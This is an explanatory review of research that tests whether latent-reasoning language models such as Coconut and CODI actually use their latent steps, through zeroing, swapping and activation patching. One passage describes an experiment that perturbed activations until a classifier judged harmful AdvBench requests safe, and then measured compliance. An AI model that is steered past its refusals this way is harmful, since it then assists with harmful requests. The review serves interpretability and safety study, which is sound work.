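| GPT-2, GSM8k-Aug | 99.3% | 69.0% | 53.6% |
| GPT-2, ProsQA | 97.7% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| GPT-2, PrOntoQA | 47.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Llama, GSM8k-Aug | 90.6% | 22.5% | 37.7% |
| Llama, ProsQA | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama, PrOntoQA | 54.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

On the logic problems, the latent models almost always gave the same answer without latent steps as with them. This agreement is too high to be chance, because each problem has two possible answers and random guesses would match only about half the time.

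Coconut's answer doesn't depend on its latent steps, although Hao and colleagues had argued that it solves these problems by exploring several branches at once in those steps. The model may still explore branches there, or may search while it reads the prompt. PrOntoQA doesn't require a search, because Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that always moving to the category with the most onward links solves every problem in it.

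On arithmetic, the answers did depend on the latent steps, although Coconut with Llama needed fewer than two of the six on average. Some answers may have changed because these models had little training in answering after only two or three latent steps, rather than because they needed the other steps. This problem doesn't affect the logic result, because those answers stayed the same despite the unfamiliar format.

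Adding steps doesn't necessarily help either. When *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) trained Coconut on arithmetic with 6 to 21 latent steps, accuracy stayed between 31.3% and 33.5%, with no upward trend.

### One model, three ways to answer

GPT-2 with Coconut solved 98.0% of ProsQA logic problems, while GPT-2 trained to answer directly solved 76.0%. This gap doesn't show that the latent steps are needed, because it may come from the written reasoning that Coconut uses in training, which the direct model never saw.

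To separate the effect of training from that of the latent steps, Dilgren and Wiegreffe used a method from Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues. They trained each model to answer in three modes: directly, after written reasoning, and after latent reasoning. Special tokens in the input select the mode. The table gives the accuracy of each mode.

| Latent method and base model | GSM8k-Aug: direct | GSM8k-Aug: written | GSM8k-Aug: latent | ProsQA: direct | ProsQA: latent |
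|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 22.4% | 41.3% | 22.1% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Coconut, Llama | 29.2% | 59.4% | 30.1% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 27.8% | 37.2% | 33.7% | 79.8% | 80.0% |
| CODI, Llama | 36.1% | 53.6% | 33.7% | 96.8% | 96.4% |

The advantage on ProsQA disappeared because the direct answers improved. Training on the reasoning seems to have taught the models to solve these problems without it.

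On arithmetic, the latent mode was clearly better than the direct mode only for CODI with GPT-2, by 5.9 percentage points. The other differences were at most 2.4 points, which could be due to chance with 1,319 test problems. For CODI with Llama, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the latent mode 2.4 points worse, while Cywiński and colleagues had found it 4.9 points better, so the result may also vary between training runs.

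This control may underestimate what latent steps can do on arithmetic, because learning three modes made the latent mode worse in all four cases. For example, CODI with Llama solved 56.0% of the arithmetic problems when trained separately and 33.7% when trained with all three modes. The control is strong evidence about the logic problems but weaker evidence about arithmetic.

### Setting one step to zero

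Early stopping removes the last steps together, so it can't test a middle step by itself. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) replaced one of six latent vectors with zeros, let the later steps recompute, and measured how often the final answer changed. They applied Coconut and CODI to GPT-2, a one-billion-parameter Llama model and Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

Flip rates reached about 10% to 20% or more in several models on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, but were mostly below 10% on CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The rate varied by step and in several cases peaked at the middle steps. It was generally higher for Coconut than for CODI, and lower for stronger base models.

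Li and colleagues conclude that arithmetic depends more on latent computation than commonsense questions do. The early-stopping results agree with this, but the flip rates alone are weak evidence. An arithmetic answer can change to any other number, while a CommonsenseQA answer has only four alternatives. The flip rate also counts changes from one wrong number to another. Small latent models get many of these problems wrong, and they may give a wrong answer only slightly more probability than the alternatives, which would make it easy to flip. Reporting the flip rate separately for problems the model originally solved would make the comparison fairer.

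They also decoded an answer after each step. On CommonsenseQA, the share of problems solved levelled off within a few steps, while on GSM8K it often kept rising up to the sixth. This measure counts a problem as solved from the first correct answer onwards, even if the model later changes its answer. A model that guessed independently among five options after each of six steps would be counted as solving 74% of the questions. Real guesses at neighbouring steps are less independent, but the stable match avoids the problem.

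### The influence of one step on another

Li and colleagues built a matrix to trace how a disturbance spreads, with one entry for each pair of an earlier step $t$ and a later step $s$.

1. They set the vector at step $t$ to zero and ran the model as far as step $s$.
2. They ended the reasoning there, fed the model the correct answer by teacher forcing, and recorded the predicted probabilities at each answer token.
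3. They did the same without the intervention.
4. They measured the difference between the two sets of predictions and averaged it over answer tokens and problems.

For one answer token, the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the probabilities of token $v$ without and with the intervention. It is zero if the two distributions are identical. If the intervention changes the probabilities of two possible tokens from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.19.

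For comparison, Li and colleagues divided written reasoning into at most six steps. At least 60% of the total influence was between neighbouring steps, compared with the 33% expected if all 15 pairs had equal influence. Latent reasoning had a lower share, and many of its strongest links skipped over steps. In Coconut, these links often ran from an early step directly to the last one. They take this to suggest that influence often bypasses the steps in between.

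The matrix can't establish that a step directly affects a much later one, because each entry measures a total effect. If step 1 affects only step 2, step 2 affects only step 3, and so on, then zeroing step 1 still changes the prediction at step 6. The effect at step 6 can even be the largest. At step 2, the model may give the correct answer little probability with or without the intervention, so the measured effect is small. By step 6, the model may give that answer a high probability, which the intervention can reduce substantially.

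A joint patch could test whether step 1 affects step 6 without going through the steps between them. The experimenter would zero step 1 and hold steps 2 to 5, including their cache entries, at their original values. Any change at step 6 must then have come directly from step 1.

The comparison with written reasoning is also uneven, because a written step contains many tokens and the intervention changes the state at only the last one. Later steps can still use information from the other tokens.

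### Copies of the same information

Two latent steps may hold the same value, just as a prompt may state a fact twice. Each step may then have a low flip rate even if the model needs at least one of them. Zeroing several steps in the same run would reveal such pairs. Six latent steps have only 63 non-empty subsets, far fewer than 20 prompt positions have, so testing every subset on the 1,319 GSM8K problems takes about 83,000 runs. Li and colleagues list testing only single steps as a limitation of their study.

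Chang and colleagues removed all the latent vectors from a Coconut-style model, and only 10.7% of its answers changed. When they kept the first vector, 8.7% changed. With all the vectors removed, no latent step could hold a copy of the missing information, so the unchanged answers must have come from the prompt and the model's weights.

### Why zero is an unusual state

A flip after zeroing doesn't prove that the step held something useful, because a vector of zeros is unlike anything the model normally receives. The effect of zeroing also differs between models. Llama and Qwen3 models rescale each vector to a standard size before it enters a layer, but a vector of zeros stays zero. The query in the first layer is then zero too, so attention gives every available position equal weight. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each input, so the zeroed step isn't exactly zero.

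*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) shows that setting latent vectors to zero can have a large effect. Kshirsagar trained Qwen3-14B to choose chess moves after latent reasoning and measured how often the moves were legal. The rate was 48% before reinforcement learning and 61% after it. Replacing the latent vectors with one fixed vector, or with random noise of similar size, made no detectable difference. Removing the latent vectors caused a small drop. Replacing them with exact zeros reduced the rate to 1% before reinforcement learning and 9% after it.

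The model played just as well with the fixed vector, which contained no information about the board. An experimenter who had tried only zeros would have concluded that the model depends heavily on its latent reasoning. This result comes from one model and one task, but it shows that when zeros hurt performance, a second test is needed.

Li and colleagues compared replacing vectors with zeros to five alternatives, including the average vector and several kinds of noise. They report that the most sensitive steps stayed the same, but that weaker or noisier replacements typically gave lower flip rates. Their ranking of steps is therefore better supported than the size of the rates, although both comparisons they present come from CODI with Llama. They acknowledge that zeroing may push the model into unnatural states, a problem it shares with other off-distribution patches.

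### Perturbing and swapping Coconut's steps

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (December 2025), Zhang, Tang and colleagues compared interventions on latent and written reasoning in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on PrOntoQA and used five latent steps.

In the first experiment, the researchers gave the models harmful requests from the AdvBench collection. They trained a simple classifier to recognise harmful requests from the models' activations. They then changed the activations in either the latent steps or the written reasoning, just enough for the classifier to rate a request as safe. The intervention counted as a success if GPT-4o judged that the model had complied with the request.

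In the second, they randomly swapped the reasoning among 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and specialist knowledge. This patches all five latent steps together, with another question as the donor.

| Model | AdvBench success: written | AdvBench success: latent | MMLU answers changed: written | MMLU answers changed: latent | MMLU accuracy, latent, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
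| LLaMA 3 8B | 50.0% | 5.0% | 52.8% | 17.9% | 60.9%, 61.0% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 57.9% | 0% | 73.1% | 7.8% | 39.7%, 40.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.9% | 9.6% | 62.3% | 11.4% | 71.3%, 69.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 11.9% | 0% | 74.9% | 23.1% | 74.4%, 71.0% |

Swapping the written reasoning lowered accuracy to between 23.7% and 43.4%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Coconut's latent steps are placeholders that carry little of the reasoning.

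The swap supports this for the models tested. In LLaMA 3 8B, replacing a question's latent vectors with those from another question changed about 179 of 1,000 answers, but accuracy stayed the same. The vectors had some influence on the output, but a question's own vectors were no more useful than another question's.

This tells us little about Coconut in general, because the models learned latent reasoning on PrOntoQA, where Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that latent steps aren't needed. Nothing in that training would have taught the models to store information about MMLU questions in the latent steps. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) tested Coconut on arithmetic with a LLaMA model and found that adding noise to the latent vectors lowered accuracy from about 34% to about 20%.

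The AdvBench comparison has another weakness. Five written steps contain many more tokens than five latent steps, so the intervention on written reasoning changed more sites. Even so, the two success rates for Qwen were close.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether Coconut training encourages shortcuts. They fine-tuned LLaMA 3 8B on MMLU questions of which about 75% had C as the correct answer, then tested it on a balanced set. About 70% of its wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% after training on the original questions.

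HotpotQA questions require combining several facts. In training, each question came with an added passage about the correct answer. The trained model was almost always right when a test question came with such a passage. It was right 13% of the time without one, and almost never when the passage was about a wrong answer. A model trained without these passages scored slightly above 60% in all three conditions.

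These are large effects, but they don't show that latent steps are responsible. The study didn't include a model trained on the same biased data without latent steps, and such a model might learn the same shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues point out that shortcut errors on HotpotQA rose from 20% after the first epoch, which used only written reasoning, to nearly 100% from the second epoch onward, when latent steps were introduced. But the second epoch was also a second pass through the biased data, which could also explain the rise.

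### Why the studies reach different conclusions

The three main studies differ more in their conclusions than in their measurements. Li and colleagues changed about 10% to 20% of answers by intervening on latent steps, and treat this as evidence that the steps matter. Zhang and colleagues changed 8% to 23% but conclude that the steps hardly matter, because swapping written reasoning changed far more answers and swapping latent vectors barely affected accuracy. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found more dependence on latent steps in arithmetic than in their other tasks, as did Li and colleagues.

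Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in how the studies intervene. *CALR* (2026) distinguishes content interventions, which supply another problem's latent vectors or the same vectors every time, from interface interventions, which supply random vectors or delete the steps. The table applies this distinction to the three studies.

| Intervention | What the model still has | If the answer stays the same | If the answer changes |
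|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | The prompt and the earlier steps | The missing steps weren't needed | They were needed, or the model isn't used to stopping there |
| Zeroing one step | The prompt, the other steps and possible copies | That step wasn't needed by itself | The step held something useful, or the zeros were disruptive |
| Swapping all steps | The prompt and realistic but unrelated vectors | The answer didn't depend on the content | The content mattered, or it conflicted with the prompt |

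A swap is most informative when the experimenter can predict the new answer. Chang and colleagues transplanted whole latent sequences between problems and changed only 2.5% of answers, compared with 95.0% for written reasoning. They still describe the latent sequences as transferable plans, because the output moved towards the donor's answer in 48.3% of cases. If this figure counts movements of any size, chance would produce about the same result.

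*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) uses a stricter test on a newer latent model. It inserts the latent thought from a "twin" of the problem and counts how often the model then gives the twin's answer.

Among the cases in Dilgren and Wiegreffe, CODI with GPT-2 on arithmetic is the safest starting point for patching experiments on Coconut and CODI. Its answers changed when they stopped the latent steps early, and it was the only one of their three-mode models whose latent reasoning clearly improved accuracy over answering directly.

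## Finding intermediate results in latent reasoning steps

Once an experimenter knows that a model's answer depends on its latent steps, they can investigate what each step holds. In arithmetic, the steps may hold the intermediate results that a person would write down. Researchers can often read these values from the latent vectors of CODI models, but patching is needed to show whether the model uses them.

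### A readable value may be unused

Researchers commonly use two methods to read a value from an activation. The logit lens applies the model's output decoder to an intermediate state to show which tokens that state would predict. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to recognise a value in the model's activations. If either method succeeds, the value is decodable, but later layers may not use it.

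In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country where a given city is located, and the model answered without writing the country. At one token, Merin replaced the part of the state that represents the country with the same part from a donor prompt. This changed the answer to the donor's capital 79 percentage points more often than replacing a random part did. At a later token, a probe identified the country with 92% to 100% accuracy from layer 12 upwards, but replacing the whole state there had no effect on the answer.

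A failed probe is also ambiguous, because the information may be present but hard to read. Merin varied one digit in a set of word problems and probed for it at the last prompt token. An ordinary probe, which saw one problem at a time, identified the digit in 12% to 27% of cases, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. A probe that could compare versions of the same problem with different digits was right 79% to 88% of the time on average in three of the four models, and more often in the fourth. The digit was therefore present, and because inputs leave such traces, a probe that seems to find the sum of 3 and 5 may be reading the 3 and the 5 instead.

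### The team-size problem

In 2025, Cywiński and colleagues looked for intermediate results in a CODI model based on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They wrote 20 templates for word problems with three calculations and filled them with numbers from 1 to 10. In one problem, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, then each member recruits 2 people. The solution is 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24.

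The model produces seven latent vectors, one at the start of the latent mode and one in each of six latent iterations. The logit lens showed 8 at the third vector and 16 at the fifth. Across 1,000 problems, the two intermediate values had a high probability at these vectors even when the model's final answer was wrong. The final answer didn't appear in the latent vectors. Cywiński and colleagues attribute this to the training texts, whose written reasoning left out the last calculation.

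They then replaced one latent vector at a time, using ten sets of numbers in each template. The replacement was an average over other prompts with the same intermediate values, an average over prompts with different ones, or a random vector. At the third and fifth vectors, same-value averages left accuracy unchanged, but different-value averages clearly lowered it. At the other vectors, neither average affected accuracy. Random vectors did not lower accuracy at the last two positions, so the model seems to stop using the latent vectors after it has processed the second intermediate value.

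Patching in an average gives better evidence here than swapping vectors between two individual prompts. One prompt may reach 8 as 3 + 5 and another as 2 + 6, so averaging over many prompts blurs the operands but keeps the sum. If the model needed the operands from the third vector, the same-value average should have lowered accuracy. The unchanged accuracy also shows that averaging itself doesn't lower accuracy, so the loss with different-value averages must come from the change in value.

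Cywiński and colleagues tested whether the model calculates with the new value. They built averaged vectors for particular values of the second result, overwrote the fifth vector with them, and counted how often the model gave the answer implied by the new value. In the team problem, replacing 16 with 20 should change the answer from 24 to 8 + 20 = 28. A donor problem in which 10 members each recruit 2 people also has 20 as its second result, but its final answer is 30, so a leaked final answer would be easy to tell apart from 28.

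They tried averages from the same template and from other templates. A third version also replaced the residual stream in every layer at the fifth position, so later positions could read only donor activations there. All three versions produced the predicted answer much more often than random vectors did, and unpatched runs almost never produced it. Together with the same-value result, this is good evidence that the fifth vector carries the second intermediate value and that the model uses it.

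### Why one patch redirects only some answers

Even so, the model often did not give the predicted answer, because the patch changes only one of several places that hold relevant information. After the patch replaces 16 with 20 in the fifth vector, the third vector still holds 8 and the prompt still contains 3, 5 and 2. Later positions can multiply 8 by 2 again, just as the model could recompute Ann's total from the prompt.

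The model may not need to recompute anything. Cywiński and colleagues found signs that it partly computes both the intermediate results and the final answer while processing the prompt, before the latent steps begin. If so, patching the fifth vector would leave some support for the original answer in place. This would also explain why latent steps raised the same model's accuracy on GSM8K by only 4.9 percentage points.

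The model normally solves only about 55% of the template problems, so even a patch that completely replaced the value would probably not produce the predicted answer much more often than that. Testing only problems that the model solves with both the old and the new numbers would distinguish failed patches from arithmetic errors.

### Removing the numbers from the prompt

Cywiński and colleagues tested what the latent vectors can do on their own by removing the prompt's competing numbers. They filled each template with 50 different sets of numbers, averaged the activations across these versions, and replaced the prompt's own activations with the averages. The averages still indicated that a team was recruiting people, but not how many. The researchers then patched in all the latent vectors together.

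| Prompt | Latent vectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | About 55% |
| Numbers averaged out | No patch | Close to 0% |
| Numbers averaged out | Original vectors | About 20% |
| Numbers averaged out | Averages from prompts with the same intermediate values | About 20% |
| Numbers averaged out | Averages from prompts with different intermediate values | Not restored |

The joint patch therefore recovers a little over a third of normal accuracy. Vectors averaged over other prompts did as well as the originals, so the intermediate values seem to account for nearly everything the latent vectors contributed. In problems like the team one, donors that share both intermediate values also share the final answer, so this test alone can't rule out leakage of that answer. The single-vector test makes leakage unlikely, since its predicted answers differed from the donors' own.

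It is less clear why accuracy didn't return to 55%. The last calculation in the team problem needs only 8 and 16, and the latent vectors hold both. The model may normally take part of the solution from the prompt, as the earlier results suggest. But an average of 50 sets of numbers is also an unusual state, which may disrupt how the model processes the prompt.

Patching latent vectors jointly into a run on another real problem avoids these unnatural averages, but it brings back the conflict between prompt and latent vectors. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, ran this test on GSM8K with GPT-2 models. Patching any one latent position recovered little of the donor's output, while patching all six gave the best recovery of any set they tested in both Coconut and CODI. With Llama, patching all six also recovered much of the donor's output in CODI,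 but hardly any in Coconut. Where joint patching worked, the latent vectors together could override a prompt that described a different problem, which no single vector could do.

### A task with known intermediate values

Word problems leave room for shortcuts, and the experimenter has to guess which intermediate values the model computes. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used a task in which each value depends on the one before it:

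$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}.$$

"Mod 50" means the remainder after division by 50. With the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the intermediate value $s_2$ is (6 × 9 + 1) mod 50 = 55 mod 50 = 5, and the answer $s_3$ is (5 × 4 + 1) mod 50 = 21. Liang and Pan call this a two-hop problem because it applies the rule twice.

They trained a small CODI model with three layers and two attention heads per layer. It reads the inputs and a start marker, runs six latent steps, then processes an end marker and an answer marker, and it predicts the result at the answer marker. The logit lens gave $s_2$ an average probability of 0.36 to 0.71 at the six latent steps, and linear probes identified it almost perfectly at every step. The last input, $x_3$, wasn't readable at any latent step but was readable at the answer marker.

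The patching experiments corrupted one input by doubling it, then copied residual states from the correct run into the corrupted one. For example, if $x_2$ changes from 9 to 18, $s_2$ becomes 9 and the answer becomes 37. When $x_3$ was corrupted, no patch at a latent step recovered the correct answer, but a patch at the answer marker after the second layer always did. The latent steps therefore supply $s_2$, and the model uses $x_3$ only at the end.

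### Recovery at each position

Corrupting $x_2$ gave a more complicated result, which Liang and Pan compared with two further experiments. In one, they swapped states between runs with the same $x_3$ but different values of $s_2$, and counted how often the recipient gave the donor's answer. In the other, they left all states unchanged but controlled which positions the answer marker could attend to.

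When Liang and Pan blocked the answer marker's attention to the start marker, all six latent steps and the end marker at once, accuracy on problems the model normally solved fell from 100% to 3.8%. Guessing among 50 numbers would give about 2%. The answer marker could still attend to all the inputs, so it evidently couldn't calculate the answer from them alone. They then ran a leave-one-in test, making one of the eight positions visible again at a time. The table shows the results, with a dash where they state no figure.

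| Position | Correct state patched into the $x_2$-corrupted run: recovery | State swapped with another run: donor's answer | Only this position visible: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 100% | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Step 1 | About 80% | 80.1% | 87% |
| Step 2 | About 70% | 71.5% | 97% |
| Step 3 | 0% | – | 94% |
| Step 4 | 0% | – | 80% |
| Step 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 47% |
| Step 6 | 0% | 0% | 28% |
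| End marker | – | 0% | 4% |

The joint block is unlikely to have destroyed the answer merely by disturbing attention, because accuracy returned to 97% in the leave-one-in tests, where seven of the eight positions were still blocked.

The first and last columns give different results for the start marker and for steps 3 and 4. Patching works best at the start marker, but the answer marker can't get the value from it directly. Steps 3 and 4 look irrelevant in the patching experiment, yet either can supply the value when the other positions are hidden.

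### Do redundant copies explain the mismatch?

Redundant copies of $s_2$ would explain most of this pattern. Liang and Pan instead take the zeros at later steps to mean that the relevant computation happens early, so what follows is an inference from their figures.

Suppose the experimenter patches step 3 in the run where $s_2$ is wrongly 9. Step 3 now holds the correct 5, but steps 1 and 2 still hold 9. The answer marker can read all three, so the wrong value may determine the answer. In the leave-one-in test the run is intact, so every copy holds 5.

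In the earlier case, where a fact was stated twice, the unpatched position held only an irrelevant word. Here, the unpatched positions hold a conflicting value that works against the patch.

The results at the early positions also fit. Each latent step builds on the previous ones, so correcting the start marker corrects every later copy. Correcting step 1 leaves the start marker wrong, and correcting step 2 leaves both the start marker and step 1 wrong. Recovery falls from 100% to 80% and then 70% as more positions stay uncorrected. The accuracy of only 4.9% from the start marker alone also makes sense if the latent steps read the value there and the answer marker then reads it from them.

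Usable copies almost certainly exist. The leave-one-in accuracies add up to about 4.3 when rescaled so that 3.8% counts as 0 and 100% as 1. If the positions made separate contributions, the sum would be 1.

The abrupt drop from about 70% at step 2 to 0% at step 3 is harder to explain. If the answer marker gave all copies equal weight, a patch at step 3 should sometimes work, because it also influences steps 4 to 6. The zero suggests that in ordinary runs the answer marker relies almost entirely on steps 1 and 2, and that the later copies are backups. Blocking attention can bring these backups into use, because attention weights always add up to 1 and the remaining positions receive extra weight. The effect of the swaps declines more gradually. A swap at step 3 still changes about half of the answers, though perhaps not always to the donor's answer.

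Two joint interventions would help show how much the model uses the later copies. The first patches step 3 in the corrupted run while preventing the answer marker from reading steps 1 and 2. If copies are the explanation, recovery should rise well above zero. The second applies the same block to a correct run without a patch, which would show whether the model can still answer from the remaining copies.

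Probes can decode a value from a step even when the model makes little use of it there. At step 6, probes identified $s_2$ almost perfectly, but neither patches nor swaps had any effect, and the answer marker reached only 28% accuracy when it could read only that step.

### Fewer readable steps in longer problems

Three-hop problems have two intermediate values, and both were readable in most of the trained models. The first was readable early in the latent steps and the second near the end marker. The patching results were consistent with this order. When early inputs were corrupted, patching the first latent steps restored the answer, and when $x_3$ was corrupted, patching at the end marker restored it best. In some training runs, however, only the second value was readable.

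With four or more hops, the step-by-step trace shrank, and only the last intermediate value, or sometimes the last two, could be read reliably. In a seven-hop problem, for example, $s_6$ appeared early in the latent steps and $s_7$ later, with no sign of the values before them. The pattern was similar with 31 hops, where Liang and Pan varied the number of latent steps from 1 to 20, the layers from 2 to 7 and the heads from 2 to 8. None of these changes reliably lengthened the trace. The trace disappeared when they trained the model without written intermediate values, so it depends on that part of CODI's training.

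The missing values could be present in a form that these methods can't detect. Merin's ordinary probes did much better when prompts differed only in their numbers, identifying both operands of simple additions at least 96% of the time. The prompts in Liang and Pan's task are just as uniform, so varied wording can't explain the missing values. Both methods could still miss a value stored in a non-linear form.

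Patching shows that the latent steps keep some information about earlier inputs. When Liang and Pan corrupted an early input, restoring particular latent steps recovered some of the answers. Recovery was generally stronger for inputs closer to the end. The model may therefore keep a summary of the early part of the problem without representing each value in turn.

### Prime and composite moduli

Such a summary can be enough because some multiplications destroy information. Multiplying a number by 25 modulo 50 gives 0 if the number is even and 25 if it is odd, so only its parity is preserved. In general, multiplying by $x$ modulo $m$ merges values in groups of $d = \gcd(x, m)$, the greatest common divisor. With a modulus of 50, 29 of the 49 possible inputs have $d > 1$ and therefore merge values. In a long problem, only about 0.7 inputs on average come after the last such input, which is why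 the end of the sequence matters most.

If the modulus is prime, no input between 1 and $m-1$ merges values, so every step is reversible and the answer continues to depend on the whole sequence. Liang and Pan found that with a modulus of 41, the late trace vanished and $s_2$ was no longer reliably readable even in two-hop problems.

We can calculate how much information each modulus destroys. Merging $d$ equally likely values loses $\log_2 d$ bits, which gives an average loss per step of

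$$\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{x=1}^{m-1}\log_2 \gcd(x,m).$$

The table sets this figure beside the accuracies that Liang and Pan report for problems with up to 32 inputs.

| Modulus | Average loss per step, in bits | Direct answer | CODI | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1.38 | 45.6% | 91.1% | 100% |
| 42 | 1.33 | 35.7% | 66.4% | 100% |
| 45 | 1.07 | 39.9% | 67.1% | 100% |
| 50 | 0.96 | 25.8% | 44.0% | 100% |
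| 44 | 0.96 | 18.4% | 34.2% | 97.3% |
| 46 | 0.59 | 5.9% | 16.7% | 93.6% |
| 49 | 0.35 | 8.5% | 20.0% | 100% |
| 41 (prime) | 0 | 5.4% | 8.7% | 100% |
| 43 (prime) | 0 | 5.3% | 8.6% | 28.7% |
| 47 (prime) | 0 | 2.1% | 8.3% | 90.9% |

CODI's accuracy closely follows how much information the modulus destroys, so prime and composite moduli differ only in degree. For example, 46 and 49 are composite but destroy little information, and CODI does poorly on them. With written reasoning, the model solved nearly all the problems for most moduli, including two of the three primes. It could therefore learn the rule but couldn't apply it over a long sequence in its latent steps.

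Liang and Pan checked that this isn't specific to modular arithmetic by replacing the multiplications with eight fixed lookup tables over 50 states and varying the share of tables that were reversible. On five-hop problems, the model showed every intermediate state in order when no table was reversible, only late ones when the share was between 20% and 80%, and none when all were reversible. With two to four hops, it showed the full sequence even when every table was reversible. Latent reasoning can therefore handle reversible steps, but the model runs out of capacity sooner than with irreversible ones.

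### Do latent steps alternate between storage and computation?

*Scratchpad Thinking* (2025) describes a more regular pattern in CODI, in which even-numbered latent steps store numbers and odd-numbered steps perform the operations. Interventions on numerical features did the most damage at the storage steps, and accuracy jumped when the researchers forced an early answer after a computation step.

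Cywiński and colleagues describe their results as largely consistent with this, although they found the intermediate values at the third and fifth vectors, which are odd-numbered. The difference may be due to numbering, because they count the vector produced at the start of the latent mode as the first of seven. If the count started one vector later, the same two vectors would be steps 2 and 4. A forum post, *latent reasoning sprint 1 tuned lens and logit lens on codi*, reports finding intermediate values most often at latents 2 and 4.

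A GPT-2 reproduction in *neverix's shortform* found readable results at the odd-numbered steps and apparently random characters at the even-numbered ones. Neverix suggests that each even-numbered step holds the result of the step before it. If so, a value that the logit lens decodes at one step is also present at the next, in a form the lens can't decode.

The alternation may have little to do with CODI's way of reasoning. Aswal and colleagues compared the tokens decoded at each latent position with the intermediate results in written solutions. They found a similar alternation in Coconut, and also in a GPT-2 model that was trained only on written reasoning and then given latent positions. They did not find it in CODI with Llama-3.2-1B. Cywiński and colleagues used the same base model but trained it differently, and all their test problems had the same number of calculations, which makes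 a regular pattern easier to see.

Aswal and colleagues also trained a control model that received fixed, learned tokens in place of its own hidden states. Its latent positions matched the written intermediate results more often overall than CODI's did, but the model depended on them less. Removing them lowered its accuracy by 5.0 percentage points, from 26.4% to 21.4%, while removing CODI's latent steps lowered accuracy by 16.2 points, from 41.8% to 25.6%.

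These controls weaken the evidence from decoded tokens, but they don't repeat the interventions in *Scratchpad Thinking*. The single-vector patches by Cywiński and colleagues are also inconclusive, because they could miss a copy of the first intermediate value in the fourth vector. A better test would patch a different value into the third vector while keeping the fourth vector and its cache entries in their original state. If the model then kept its original answer more often than after patching the third vector alone, the fourth vector would contain a usable copy.

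## What the activations of written reasoning carry

Each token in a written chain of reasoning has a hidden state. That state may encode only the text so far, or it may also encode a result the model hasn't written yet, or the correct value where the model wrote a wrong one. To test this, researchers copy states from a run with written reasoning into a run that has to answer directly. The second run's prompt contains the problem but not the reasoning, so if these states improve its answers more than control states do, they carry useful information.

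### Patching reasoning tokens into a direct answer

Dura and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on 32 problems from SVAMP, a collection of simple arithmetic word problems. Half need one operation and half need two. The model solved 21 of the 32 with written reasoning and 10 without. The search for useful states has five steps.

1. The donor run writes out its reasoning, and the experimenters save the output of every attention head at every reasoning token.
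2. They copy one head's output from one reasoning token to the position after "The answer is" in the direct run, and record the prediction for the next token. They repeat this for every reasoning token and all 336 heads.
3. They label each reasoning token with its part of speech, such as plural noun, past-tense verb or number, and average each head's effects over the tokens with the same label.
4. For each label, they select the three heads with the best average. If a head is among the best for several labels, it keeps only the label where it did best.
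5. They patch all the selected heads together, at the same recipient position.

Grouping by part of speech reduces the noise in single-token results, but it assumes that tokens with the same label serve similar functions. In "3 + 4 = 7", all three numbers have the same label, although two are inputs and one is the result. Dura and colleagues acknowledge that grouping by arithmetic or semantic labels might change the ranking of the heads.

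The method is called sequential because it goes through the donor tokens one by one. All the patches go into one recipient position in a single pass, so the joint patch combines several heads but not several generation steps, and it can't show whether the model needs a series of reasoning states in order. The patched head outputs can also come from different donor tokens, which creates a combination that no single token produced.

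Patching one head at a time had no meaningful effect. Dura and colleagues measured the joint patch in two ways. The first is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the patched run's next-token probabilities $P$ and the reasoning run's $Q$:

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q).$$

The first measure is 0 for identical predictions and about 0.69 for predictions with no overlap. The second is a recovery score for the margin, which is the logit of the correct token minus the highest logit of any other token. The table gives the averages, and its third column is calculated from its second column.

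| Donor | Divergence from the reasoning run | Share of the divergence removed | Margin recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.387 | – | – |
| Reasoning about the same problem | 0.242 | 38% | 0.178 |
| Reasoning about another problem | 0.259 | 33% | 0.096 |
| Random activations | 0.402 | −4% | −0.003 |

On average, the same-problem patch therefore closes less than a fifth of the margin gap. One problem, with a recovery of 0.93, accounts for about a sixth of that average. In that problem, the direct run already gave the target token a probability of 88%, yet the model's full answer was wrong both with and without reasoning. This can happen because both measures use only the first token of the answer. The written reasoning also led to a wrong answer in about a third of the problems, where a lower divergence means that the patch moved the recipient towards a mistake.

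### What transfers between problems

Donors from other problems reduced the divergence 88% as much as same-problem donors, but recovered only 54% as much of the margin. Most of the shift in the overall predictions therefore doesn't depend on the problem. Dura and colleagues take this as evidence of partly reusable signals that support reasoning. The signals could also reflect format, because the donor's prompt contains a worked example with reasoning and the recipient's contains only an answer.

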